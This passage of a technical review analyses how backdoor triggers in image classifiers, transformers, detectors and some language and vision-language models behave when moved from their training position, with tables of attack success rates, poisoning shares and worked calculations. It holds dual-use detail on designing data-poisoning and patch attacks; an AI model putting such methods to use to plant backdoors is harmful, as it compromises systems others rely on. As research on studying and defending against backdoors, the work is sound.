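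Both comparisons are consistent with a network trained on a fixed trigger not responding to the trigger once it has moved. But the gates add little independent evidence, because the method fits them to the network's output, so images with similar outputs will tend to have similar gates. They also don't show where in the network the response disappears. An early filter may still respond to the moved square while a later layer discards the response, as the dense layer did in the six-cell example. Comparing the early feature maps before and after a move would show whether the early filters still respond.

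In a test closer to a practical attack, Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images stamped with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with random transformations classified all the photographs they show as "deer", the target label, while the network trained with a fixed trigger gave the correct labels. The same happened with pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10. They used only a few pictures and reported no success rate. Distance also changes the trigger's size and sharpness, so the result supports the practical conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of position.

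### Stamping before or after augmentation

The order of two training steps affects how far the location test generalises. Li and colleagues first padded each photograph by 4 pixels and cut out a random 32-pixel square, which shifted the content by up to 4 pixels in each direction. They stamped the trigger afterwards, so the photographs moved during training but the trigger always covered the same nine pixels. This setup resembles the letter experiment in which 25 letters appeared everywhere and the 26th stayed in one quarter of the image.

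An attacker who controls the whole training process can add the trigger after the images are augmented. An attacker who only supplies the data cannot, because whoever trains the network will augment images that already contain the trigger. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SFIBA* that this augmentation can change the trigger's position.

With the same padding and cropping, the reverse order would have two opposing effects. There are nine possible offsets in each direction, so 81 possible crops. For a square 3 pixels wide in the bottom right corner, they divide as follows:

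| State of the trigger after cropping | Crops |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25 |
| Partly cut off | 24 |
| Gone | 32 |

The complete trigger would therefore appear at 25 positions, up to 4 pixels from the corner in each direction, which should widen the area where the attack works. But about 40 percent of the crops would have the target label and no part of the trigger, which should weaken the attack. A trigger near the middle of the image would avoid this problem because it would appear complete in every crop, at 81 positions.

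*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) tested a 3-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The researchers stamped it only on images that already belonged to the target class, after altering those images to make them harder to recognise. They trained networks with and without augmentation (random flips and 2-pixel crops) and measured the share of test images with the trigger that each network wrongly assigned to the target class. Without augmentation, a trigger in one corner worked about as well as one repeated in all four corners. With augmentation, the single-corner trigger became almost useless, while the four-corner trigger worked better than before. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which encourages the network to rely on a trigger that is still visible.

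Their result may overstate the damage to an ordinary backdoor. In their experiment, every stamped image really belonged to the target class, so the network could learn the label from the object whenever augmentation disrupted the trigger. In the attack studied by Li and colleagues, most stamped images came from other classes, so the network could not learn the target label from the objects in those images.

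The random transformations in the table above also came after stamping, but they never cut off the trigger, and the attack succeeded every time with the corner square. This suggests that moving a trigger after stamping makes an attack more tolerant of movement, provided that enough of the trigger survives. Turner and colleagues did not test the trigger at new positions, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary augmentation has the same effect. To find out, one could train two networks that differ only in the order of stamping and augmentation, then measure the attack's success at every position. If stamping came first, the sharp drop after two or three pixels might disappear or occur further from the corner.

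### A proof that a moved trigger fails

Yin and colleagues argue mathematically that moving a trigger disables it. They consider an invisible trigger, which changes the pixels in a small rectangle only slightly, and assume that the network predicts the target label when the trigger is in its training position. According to their lemma, if the trigger moves to a rectangle that does not overlap the original one, the predicted probability of the target class is below 0.5.

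The proof replaces the network with kernel regression. The justification is the theory of the neural tangent kernel, according to which very wide networks trained by gradient descent behave much like such a method. Yin and colleagues measure the similarity of two images by

K(x, x′) = exp(−2γ ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences and γ determines how quickly similarity falls as they grow. The predicted probability of the target class is then

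φ(x) = (A + S) / (C + S)

Here A is the total similarity of x to the clean training images in the target class, C is its total similarity to all clean training images, and S is its total similarity to the stamped training images. The proof assumes that half the training images are stamped, a much larger share than in any of the experiments above.

The argument starts from a clean image of another class, for which φ is below 0.5. Adding an invisible trigger at a new position hardly changes the pixels or the similarities, so φ should remain below 0.5. But the same reasoning would apply at the training position, where the proof requires an equally small change to have a large effect. Keeping φ below 0.5 also doesn't rule out the target label, because with more than two classes a probability of 0.4 can still be the highest.

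A simpler calculation shows why a moved trigger would fail under this kernel. Take one photograph that is in the training set in both a clean and a stamped version, and suppose that the trigger changes the pixels by the same amounts wherever it is. Let D be the squared distance between the two versions. The distances from a test version of the same photograph are:

| Test image | Squared distance to stamped version | Squared distance to clean version |
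|---|---|---|
| No trigger | D | 0 |
| Trigger at training position | 0 | D |
| Trigger moved, no overlap | 2D | D |

An image with the moved trigger differs from the stamped version in two places, because the pattern is missing from one and present in the other. Compared with the image without a trigger, its distances to the stamped and clean versions are both larger by D. This multiplies both similarities by the same factor, so the balance between the two versions does not change. The calculation also holds for a visible trigger.

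It does depend on comparing each pixel only with the pixel in the same place. A network that pools over positions needs a different kernel. If k measures the similarity of two patches, the contrast in its simplest form is:

Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)  (same positions only)

Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)  (all pairs of positions)

Swapping the trigger with a background patch in the test image changes the first sum, because the trigger no longer lines up with the trigger in the stamped training images. The swap leaves the second sum unchanged, because every patch is still compared with every other. The same distinction between a dense last layer and global average pooling appears in Perin and Deny's theory of wide networks.

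The lemma therefore cannot hold in general for networks that pool over all positions. If padding and subsampling do not disturb the feature map, a pooled network should respond to the moved trigger much as it did to the original, except for the effect of covering different pixels. The ResNets in the experiments pool over positions, yet the backdoor still failed when the trigger moved, so this failure needs another explanation. The lemma also does not cover the sharp drop that Li and colleagues found after a two-pixel move, because a 3-pixel square moved that far still overlaps its original position.

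### Larger images and pretrained networks

The location tests on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether moving the trigger a few pixels would matter as much in a larger photograph. Two or three pixels in an image 32 pixels wide correspond to 14 to 21 pixels in one 224 pixels wide. If the effect depends on the subsampling grid, the distance in pixels should matter, but if it depends on how close the trigger is to the border, the distance relative to the image size may matter more.

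Liu and colleagues report that triggers also had very little effect away from their training position in more advanced convolutional networks on a large dataset. They base this on the success rate averaged over all positions, which can be low even when a trigger works over a sizeable area. For example, if an attack on images 224 pixels wide always worked within a square 50 pixels wide and failed everywhere else, its average would be only about 5 percent. Its trigger could still be moved much farther without failing than the triggers in the CIFAR-10 attacks.

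Pretraining could also help a backdoor work at new positions, since pretrained networks often recognised new objects away from their training position. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained AlexNet on 128-pixel photographs of cats and dogs, with a picture of a tennis ball as the trigger. The attack succeeded 84 percent of the time when the ball was placed at random positions in the test images, but its position had varied in training too, so the result doesn't show what pretraining contributed.

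One result from semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, does conflict with the location tests. *ConSeg* (2025) reports that attack success in street scenes remained high when the trigger moved to random positions or far from its position in training. The evidence is thin at the largest distances, since only two test images were suitable for a move of 230 pixels. The task may explain part of the difference. A segmentation network has to recognise cars and pedestrians across the whole scene, and it commonly applies the same final classifier to every cell of the feature map. Training also often includes random crops and changes of scale, which would move a trigger already stamped on the image. Testing the same trigger with and without these crops would show how much of its tolerance to being moved comes from the task and how much from movement during training.

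## What makes a backdoor work at any position?

A backdoor can work at new positions because the architecture processes all positions the same way, or because the trigger appeared in several places during training. Experiments support both explanations. But pooling has worked better for sound and text than for images, and in many experiments that appear to test movement, the trigger stays at its training position.

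### Replacing dense layers with pooling

In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) built two versions of several networks. One gave every cell of the last feature map its own weights, and the other used global average pooling. They trained each version with the trigger at one of three positions, tested it with the trigger at all three, and ran every experiment ten times. They defined the success rate as the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the backdoor activated.

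The sound networks recognised short spoken commands. The trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. In a large network without pooling, the attack succeeded only when the tone was at its training position. With pooling, it succeeded at all three positions, although the tone was always at the same position during training.

The result was less clear for a smaller network, where pooling removed 92 percent of the weights. With 30 commands to tell apart, the pooled network no longer learned the backdoor, even at the training position. With ten commands, pooling generally raised the backdoor's success rate at new positions but lowered it at the training position.

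The text networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was a nonsensical five-word phrase. One design applied filters three to five words wide, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response in the whole review. In this design, the phrase's position made no difference, with or without average pooling afterwards. In the other two designs, average pooling made the phrase almost equally effective at every position, but its success rate never exceeded 65 percent. Without pooling, a phrase at the beginning of a test review worked wherever it had been in training, while other combinations of training and test positions were less successful.

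Koffas and colleagues stamped an 8-pixel square with a random pattern on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, in the upper left corner, the middle or the lower right corner. The backdoor worked at least 90 percent of the time when the square was in the position used in training. Elsewhere it worked at most about 33 percent of the time, even with pooling, and stamping many more images hardly changed this.

### Why pooling was not enough for images

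Koffas and colleagues explain their results partly by arguing that a network must be large enough to learn the backdoor from a few examples, and that the attack works better when the network can overfit. The small sound network fits the first point, since pooling reduced its ordinary accuracy from 88.1 to 85.8 percent with 30 commands but raised it slightly with ten. In the text networks, attack success increased to as much as 85 percent when training continued after the error on held-out reviews had started to rise, which fits the second point.

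Both explanations concern how well a network learns the trigger. They do not explain why the image network, which had learned it, responded to it in only one place.

Averaging itself may also have weakened the backdoor in text. In one of the designs, a review of 250 words produces a feature map of 124 cells, and the filters are three words wide. Such a filter fits inside the five-word phrase in three places, which local pooling merges into two cells. If each of these cells has a response of r and the others have none, the two kinds of global pooling give:

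maximum = r

average = 2r / 124 ≈ 0.016 r

The network would need large weights to act on such a small signal, and longer training gives the weights time to grow. The problem is milder for the square, which fills a sixteenth of the image, and for the tone, which fills about 15 percent of a one-second recording.

The image result is better explained if the channels still carry position information after pooling, as Islam and colleagues showed with a network that could identify an object's location from pooled values. Koffas and colleagues suggest instead that deeper convolutional networks discard spatial information before the pooling layer, but a network without that information could not restrict its response to one corner.

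The number of weights helps identify where this information came from. Pooling removed 19,200 weights (10 × 128 × 15) from the image network. A last feature map of 4 by 4 cells with 128 channels and ten classes would give exactly this number, so the network probably subsampled the 32-pixel image by a factor of 8. If the squares touched the edges, the two corner positions were 24 pixels apart in each direction, which is a multiple of 8. Both squares then lined up with the sampling grid in the same way, so subsampling cannot explain why a trigger learned in one corner failed in the other.

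Zero padding could explain why position mattered in the image experiment, because the upper left square has zeros above it and to its left, while the lower right square has them below it and to its right. The text networks support this explanation, because their feature map sizes show that their convolutions used no padding, and pooling made position almost irrelevant in them. One text design had no convolution, so its pooled version averaged word vectors and could not respond to word order. Repeating the image experiment with full padding would test the explanation directly.

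### Training with several positions

The other way to make a trigger work in more places is to move it during training. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Salem, Wen and colleagues gave each stamped image a new random pattern at one of four positions. The attack succeeded on 100 percent of test images for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity photographs. When a second network generated the patterns, success on CIFAR-10 was still 100 percent with 8 or 16 positions. Allowing every position significantly reduced both attack success and accuracy on clean images.

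These tests used the same positions as training, so they show that a network can learn 16 positions but not whether it also responds between them. Flipping and cropping the test images come closer to testing new positions. With random patterns at four positions, success was 93.4 percent after a flip and 89.2 percent after random crops that shifted the image by up to 4 pixels. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, flipping reduced the fixed corner square's success to about 1 percent. A mirrored random pattern is another random pattern, so the flip changed little about the trigger except its position. But it may have moved some triggers from one training position to another.

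Varying a trigger's position during training does not always make a network ignore position. In another experiment, Salem and colleagues gave each target label its own region of the image and again used random patterns, which contained no information about the label. The network still chose the intended label almost every time, so it must have used the trigger's location. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* states that, in general, a trigger placed at many positions during training will work anywhere, but this can hold only if the target label is the same at every position.

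The share of training images that must be stamped is also uncertain. On handwritten digits, Salem and colleagues had to stamp 30 percent of the training data for their generated triggers to work perfectly, or about 10 percent if they trained the generator beforehand. But in the earlier ResNet-18 experiment, stamping 0.3 percent was enough for the butterfly trigger to work at random positions, so varying the position doesn't always require stamping a large share of the data. The butterfly always looked the same and had one target label, whereas the generated triggers varied in appearance and had to indicate one of ten labels.

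### From one training position to two

Liu and colleagues tested triggers at positions not used in training. They used DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image. During training, they always put the trigger in the top left corner of images 640 pixels wide and relabelled every object in those images as "person". With triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide, the attack changed only 3.6 to 4.4 percent of objects as intended, averaged over 144 test positions.

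The average was higher within an area 80 pixels wide around the training position, ranging from 12.8 percent for the smallest trigger to 51.3 percent for the largest. Liu and colleagues conclude that, locally, larger triggers work somewhat farther from the training position. However, they moved the 10-pixel trigger in steps of 5 pixels and a 50-pixel trigger in steps of 2, so that both had the same number of test positions. As a result, the small trigger moved up to about 60 pixels and the large one only about 25. The large trigger always overlapped its training position, which could account for much of the difference.

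Adding a second training position made the trigger work in many more places. With a 50-pixel trigger, average success over the whole image was 5.9 percent for one training position and 17.4 to 47.4 percent for two, depending on which two were used. If each position had only made the trigger work nearby, the average for two would have been about 12 percent. Success was still lower far from both positions, especially when the two were far apart.

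A likely explanation for this gain is that the network learned one response for both positions instead of two separate ones, and that this shared response extended to other places. The data alone cannot explain the gain, because in the earlier example with 49 patches, a second training position would still leave 2⁴⁷ of the 2⁴⁸ sets of patches that fit the data.

For their main attack, Liu and colleagues used pictures of a mug from several angles, at random sizes and positions. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of this attack and one with a fixed trigger in the top left corner. All triggers were 50 pixels wide in the tests.

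| Attacker's goal | Fixed trigger, training position | Fixed trigger, average over image | Mug, average over image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel all objects as one class | 85.2 | 4.5 | 82.6 |
| Make objects disappear | 96.7 | 16.2 | 90.6 |
| Create false objects of one class | 100.0 | 27.4 | 99.6 |
| Average of all six goals | 94.4 | 20.5 | 91.4 |

The fixed trigger worked in more places when the goal was to create false objects. These objects appear around the trigger, so a local response from the detector may be enough, whereas relabelling all objects requires the trigger to affect distant parts of the image.

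The mug differed from the fixed trigger in appearance, viewing angle and size as well as position, so the table doesn't show how much position alone contributed. The comparison of one and two training positions better isolates the effect of position. The attacker also had to control training and stamp a large share of the images, 30 percent to relabel objects and 70 percent to make them disappear.

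### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker who photographs a real object will rarely capture it in the same place twice, so its position will vary across the training data. Ordinary image collections can contain such variation too. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes how Wenger and colleagues searched large collections for everyday objects that could serve as triggers because they naturally appear alongside other things.

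The mug experiments were less realistic than this. Liu and colleagues pasted pictures of the mug into other photographs for both training and testing. This covers changes of angle, size and position, but not the lighting or blur that would affect a real mug in front of a camera.

*ConSeg*, a segmentation study, used a cut-out picture of a motorbike as a trigger to make the network label riders as road. The attack changed 94 to 99 percent of the riders' pixels as intended when the motorbike was 155 to 293 pixels from its training position, in images 256 pixels wide. That share was about 94 percent with pictures of other motorbikes, and 89 to 96 percent when the motorbike was on surfaces such as roads or buildings.

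This tolerance may arise because the network had already learned to recognise motorbikes, which have their own class and appear in many places in street scenes. The attackers also labelled the pasted trigger as a motorbike, so the backdoor could use an existing detector that works at any position. A CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, had to learn to detect its grey square from scratch.

The results might also be this uniform because the network mislabelled many riders as road even without the trigger. Riders occupy few pixels, so these errors would hardly affect overall accuracy on clean images. Measuring how often the network labelled riders as road without an added motorbike would test this explanation.

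### What a position ablation can show

Attack papers often include an ablation, which changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. In many position ablations, the researchers train a new network for each trigger position and test it with the trigger in the same place. High success at every position shows that an attacker can choose any position before training, but it doesn't show that the trigger will still work if it moves afterward. Even a locally connected network could pass such a test.

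Clean images contain no trigger, so moving the trigger in the test images cannot change a network's accuracy on them. If a study reports different clean-image accuracy for different trigger positions, the researchers must have trained more than one network rather than only moving the trigger.

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) tests a backdoor that makes an image-captioning model insert a chosen text into its captions, an experiment Lyu (2025) also reports in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*. The attack succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time for triggers of four sizes, with the trigger in any of four corners, at the centre or at random positions. This does not show that the attack tolerates a change of position after training, because the trigger apparently moved in training as well. One measure of caption quality on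 clean images, which contain no trigger, varied between 104.2 and 113.8 across these settings.

The same reasoning applies to *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which attacked segmentation of street scenes. They put the trigger at the centre of the target object, at a random point on it, or at a random point outside it. The attack made the network label cars as road with 94, 89 and 70 percent success respectively, and label cars as people with 94, 93 and 90 percent. Accuracy on clean images again differed between the settings, which suggests that they trained a separate network for each. They also set the trigger's position relative to the object, not the image, so the experiment shows how well a network learns to link a trigger to an object at different distances.

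*BadBone* (2026) attacked pretrained image networks that users adapt to new tasks. A trigger at the centre raised the rate of wrong answers by 42.0 percentage points over the baseline, and one in the bottom right corner by 41.5. The comparison lists accuracy on clean images for each position, so it too probably involved training separately for each one. *SoK* (2023), a broad comparison of triggers for image classifiers, found that no position was best in every setting, though some networks seemed to learn the trigger more easily at certain positions. This finding is about where the trigger is placed during training, not about moving it afterwards.

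The table sorts the experiments by whether they tested the trigger at positions missing from training.

| Experiment | Positions in training | Positions in the test | New positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, corner square | One | Across the image | Yes |
| Koffas and colleagues | One of three | All three | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed trigger | One or two | 144 across the image | Yes |
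| *ConSeg* | One | 155 to 293 pixels away | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, mug | Random | 144 across the image | Mostly covered by training |
| Salem and colleagues, main tests | 4 to 16 | The same | No |
| Lyu | Six settings | Apparently the same | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three settings relative to the object | Apparently the same | No |
| *BadBone* | Centre or corner | Probably the same | Probably not |

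Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, make a similar criticism of backdoor research in general. They argue that most studies test either the exact training trigger or variations that training already included. To measure what happens with a trigger the network has never encountered, they define a generalisation gap:

gap = max(0, ASR with the training trigger − average ASR with new triggers)

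Feng and colleagues' definition of the generalisation gap concerns changes in the trigger as a whole, but it can also describe changes in position. For the fixed trigger of Liu and colleagues, the gap is about 74 percentage points. The average used to calculate it includes the training position, but this makes little difference because it is only one of 144 positions. The same subtraction gives about 3 points for the mug, but this is not a generalisation gap in Feng and colleagues' sense, because the mug had already appeared all over the image in training.

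Testing every combination of training and test position can also give results that we would not expect from either cause alone. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) ran such a test on film reviews, adding a trigger to 5 percent of the training texts. A trigger that always came after the tenth word in training also worked well elsewhere, and it succeeded even more often at the start or end of a text than at its training position. Random training positions lowered the success rate and weakened transfer to other positions, the opposite of the results for the butterfly and the detector. One possible reason is that the training examples with the trigger already belonged to the target class, as in the experiment by Turner and colleagues, so the model had little need to learn a trigger that random placement made harder to learn.

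## Are vision transformers less tied to position?

A vision transformer cuts the image into square cells and processes them all with the same weights. Moving a pattern by exactly one cell therefore produces the same initial response in a new place, but moving it by one pixel changes the response. In the main comparison so far, backdoor triggers worked at far more positions in a transformer than in convolutional networks, but the researchers moved the trigger by whole cells in the transformer and by single pixels in the convolutional networks.

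### Cells and position vectors

A common design divides an image 224 pixels wide into 14 by 14 cells of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns the cell at position p into a vector, called a token:

token_p = E x_p + pos_p

Here x_p is the list of the cell's pixel values, E is the same matrix for every cell, and pos_p is a vector the network learns for that position. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that multiplying every cell by E amounts to a convolution with a 16-pixel filter that moves 16 pixels at a time. A transformer therefore shares weights across positions, as a convolutional network does, but it subsamples by a factor of 16 in its first step.

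A small example of the effect uses a row of eight pixels, cells four pixels wide, and a single row of E with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The pattern is 1 0 1 0.

| Position of the pattern | First cell | Second cell | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the first cell | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 2 and 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | −2 and 0 |
| Two pixels to the right | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
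| Four pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 and 2 |

When the pattern moves by a whole cell, the response of 2 moves with it. Moving the pattern by one pixel reverses the sign, and moving it by two pixels spreads it over both cells.

A small sticker in front of a camera will rarely line up with a cell. A 16-pixel square has 43,681 possible positions (209 in each direction), and it fits a cell exactly at only 196 of them (0.45 percent). It overlaps four cells at 87 percent of the positions.

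After this first step, the tokens pass through layers of attention, which let every token take in information from all the others. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no cell and collects the information that the network uses to classify the image. In the first layer, if we ignore normalization, the following score determines how much the class token takes from cell p:

score_p = q · W E x_p + q · W pos_p

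The vector q and the matrix W are learned, and the weight of each cell is proportional to the exponential of its score. When a trigger moves to another cell, the part of its score that depends on content stays the same, but the part that depends on position changes. If the position part is 1 lower in the new cell, the trigger's weight relative to an unchanged cell falls to 37 percent of its earlier value.

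Without position vectors, the order of the cells would not affect a vision transformer's classification, so swapping the trigger with a background cell would change nothing. With position vectors, the transformer can learn to detect the trigger either anywhere or only at a fixed position. A large contribution from the trigger's content can outweigh the differences between positions, while a large contribution from position can restrict the response to one cell.

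### Adversarial patches that fit a cell

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the transformer DeiT-small with a ResNet50 of similar size and accuracy, trained with the same settings. They replaced one cell of an image with a patch of noise, which they optimised for up to 10,000 steps to make the network err. Among images that both networks had classified correctly, one patch changed the prediction to any wrong class for 61.5 percent with DeiT-small and 30.6 percent with ResNet50. Two patches raised the rates to 95.4 and 59.3 percent.

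The patches did more than hide part of the object. When Gu and colleagues applied ordinary image corruptions to 32 cells at once, they fooled DeiT-small only 1.8 percent of the time. They attribute the transformer's weakness to attention, because an optimised patch can attract much of the attention weight. In support of this, Mixer, a network that uses the same kind of cells but no attention, was fooled 31.4 percent of the time, about as often as ResNet50.

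Gu and colleagues also mapped the fooling rate cell by cell. It was similar everywhere in the transformers but highest near the centre in the ResNets. ResNet18 showed the same pattern on photographs with the main object in a corner, so the usual position of objects does not explain it. They suggest that central pixels influence more units in a ResNet, whereas every cell in a transformer interacts equally with all the others. They optimised a new patch for each cell, so the maps show where an attacker can place a patch but not whether a finished patch still works after it is moved.

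To test that, they shifted finished patches. The table shows the fooling rate (%) after the shift for patches 16 and 112 pixels wide.

| Patch width and shift | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels, shifted by 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 pixels, shifted by 16 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 16 pixels, shifted by 32 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| 112 pixels, shifted by 4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
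| 112 pixels, shifted by 16 | 5.8 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 54.0 |
| 112 pixels, shifted by 64 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 30.8 |

Shifting the small patch by one pixel made it almost useless in all four networks. Shifting it by exactly one cell left it with some effect, but only in the transformers. Gu and colleagues describe patches shifted by one cell as still highly effective, but this overstates the effect of the small ones. If the figures are comparable, a one-cell shift reduced the rate from 61.5 to 8.4 percent for DeiT-small and from 63.3 to 29.2 percent for DeiT-tiny.

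The effect also weakened with distance, even though E x_p is the same in every cell that the patch fills exactly. Position vectors could explain this. The surrounding parts of the image could too, because Gu and colleagues had optimised each patch for one place in one photograph.

### Patches that do not fit a cell

An attacker can also make a patch for a position that is not aligned with the cells, and it can still fool the model, though less often than an aligned patch. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions and left them there, the fooling rate for DeiT-small was 47.9 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for aligned patches.

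Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, found even less dependence on alignment with a stronger attack. They tried the patch at every aligned position and at 169 unaligned ones, where it covered a quarter of each of four neighboring cells, then continued with the most promising fifth of each kind. On DeiT-small, aligned patches disturbed the network's scores more on average, but both kinds eventually caused errors on all 1,000 images. On XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, unaligned patches were slightly more effective, leaving 4.9 percent of images correctly classified, compared with 6.7 percent for aligned patches.

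ResNet-50 was hardly safer, with 1.2 percent of images still classified correctly under the more effective of the two kinds of patch. Gu and colleagues found a large difference between architectures, but they averaged over positions, while Croce and Hein let the attacker choose the best position for each image. A ResNet may resist a patch at most positions and still be fooled at some position in nearly every photograph.

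All these patches were tested in the same positions where they were made. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) instead placed a single patch at random positions, both while making it and while testing it on many photographs. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images whose classification changed to the attacker's target class.

| Patch width | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
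|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 59.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 64 pixels | 96.8 | 69.6 | 64.3 |
| 80 pixels | 99.6 | 97.1 | 88.7 |

Fewer than one in 200 positions of an 80-pixel patch line up with the 16-pixel cells, so nearly all the successes on the two ViT networks came from unaligned positions. Besides their area, larger patches have the advantage of filling complete cells at any position. An 80-pixel patch always fills at least 16 cells and a 48-pixel patch at least four, while a 16-pixel patch fills one only if it is aligned. The part of the patch that falls in each cell still varies with position, so the patch has to work at many alignments.

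Swin, which computes attention within local windows, was the most vulnerable network in this test, but Gu and colleagues had found Swin as robust as convolutional networks against small patches made for individual images. The ranking of architectures therefore depends on the attack. A result for one type of patch is weak evidence about another type, and even weaker evidence about backdoor triggers.

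### Backdoor triggers in both architectures

In *PASTA*, Liu and colleagues compared triggers in convolutional networks and transformers. They trained each backdoor with the trigger at one position, then measured its success rate averaged over positions. The experiments differed in several ways besides architecture.

| | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
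| Images | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | ImageNet | ImageNet, 224 pixels wide |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pretrained | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Final stage | Two dense layers | Global average pooling | Class token |
| Trigger width | 3 pixels | 3 or 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training position | Top left or centre | Top left | Centre |
| Step between test positions | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 16 pixels |
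| Average success (percent) | About 10 | 5.0 or 7.5 | 79.8 or 99.3 |

The transformer's higher figure is for a trigger that replaced the cell's pixels, and its lower figure is for a trigger added to them. ResNet-18's higher figure is for the larger trigger.

The small convolutional network's 10 percent is about chance level. With ten equally common classes, a network unaffected by the trigger would still assign 10 percent of all test images to the target class. If the trigger worked only at its training position, the average over 900 positions would be 10.1 percent. The result suggests that the test included images from the target class and that the trigger had almost no effect away from its training position.

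For ResNet-18, chance is 0.1 percent, so the trigger worked at some other positions. But the averages probably do not cover the whole image. Liu and colleagues show results for the first 10 steps in each direction for the 3-pixel trigger and the first 30 for the 9-pixel one. The small trigger has 49,284 possible positions on an image 224 pixels wide, so complete success at all 100 positions shown would raise the average over the whole image by only 0.2 percentage points. If the averages instead cover only the positions shown, they are equivalent to complete success at about 5 of 100 positions for the small trigger and 68 of 900 for the larger one.

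The larger map also ends after 30 steps, just before the trigger might have worked again. ResNet-18 subsamples by a factor of 32, so the alignment from training recurs after 32 pixels. In the transformer experiment, the trigger moved in steps of 16 pixels, so it was always in its training alignment. The experiment did not test any position between cells, so it cannot rule out that the trigger works only when aligned. If it does, the average of 99.3 percent over 196 positions would fall to about 0.5 percent over all 43,681.

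The transformer also had the advantage of a larger trigger, which covered 28 times the area of the smaller ResNet-18 trigger and three times that of the larger one. The comparison with the small convolutional network is even weaker, because the image size, the final stage and apparently the pretraining also differed. A fairer test would use the same images and trigger for a pretrained ResNet and a pretrained transformer, and test every pixel offset within a 32-pixel square at several places in the image.

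Even so, a trigger that the transformer learned in one central cell worked in almost all the other cells, none of which overlap it. No convolutional image classifier in the earlier experiments generalized this way after training with the trigger at a single position.

### Triggers in the corner

The training position mattered even in the transformer. When Liu and colleagues added a trigger to the top left cell during training, it worked well only in that cell's row and column, which make up 27 of the 196 cells. Position vectors could explain this if cells in the same row or column have similar vectors, because the trigger's token would then change less when the trigger moves within that row or column than when it moves elsewhere. Triggers trained at the centre were weak in the four corner cells.

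A stronger trigger worked in more cells. When Liu and colleagues made the pixel changes eight times larger, average success for a centred trigger rose from 67.0 to 98.9 percent. This may be because, in the formula for the token, doubling the trigger doubles its contribution to E x_p but leaves pos_p unchanged, so position matters less to the sum.

Adding a second training position also helped when neither position was in a corner. Two positions nearer the centre raised the average for the added trigger from 79.8 to roughly 90 percent, while two opposite corners gave only 68.8 percent. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues found a similar gain from adding a second training position for an object detector.

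Trigger position may also explain the most puzzling figures in *PASTA*. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a fixed pattern on the image, here one cell in size. The attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time at the training position, but only 1 to 15 percent of the time on average over all cells. This looks inconsistent with the 99.3 percent for the centred trigger, which also replaced a cell.

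Part of the variation comes from chance. Let a be the average success, c the success expected by chance, and f the share of cells where the trigger works. If success is complete in those cells and at chance level elsewhere, then

a = f + (1 − f) · c, so f = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The table applies this to the four BadNets results, assuming equally common classes and a test that includes the target class.

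| Images | Average success (percent) | Chance (percent) | Equivalent number of cells out of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14.3 | 10 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.2 | 1 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The trigger therefore worked in only a few cells, and on ImageNet in hardly any besides the one used in training. Liu and colleagues do not explain why. BadNets triggers commonly sit in a corner, and Liu and colleagues' own added trigger also worked in few cells when it was placed there. A corner position would fit these results, though differences in the pattern or the training could have contributed.

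Other triggers worked almost everywhere in the same kind of transformer. BadViT, an attack that optimises the trigger pattern to attract attention, had an average success rate of at least 99.8 percent on all four tasks. With the cells aligned in every case, average success ranged from about 1 to 100 percent, depending on the trigger and how the attacker trained the network. The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether a trigger works at new positions.

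### Where the network represents the trigger

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked at what a trigger changes inside the network. They used transformers with 16-pixel cells and 12 layers, trained on small photographs with various triggers. For each layer l, they subtracted the activity for a clean image from the activity for its stamped version and averaged the difference over many images:

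r_l = average of (stamped activity − clean activity)

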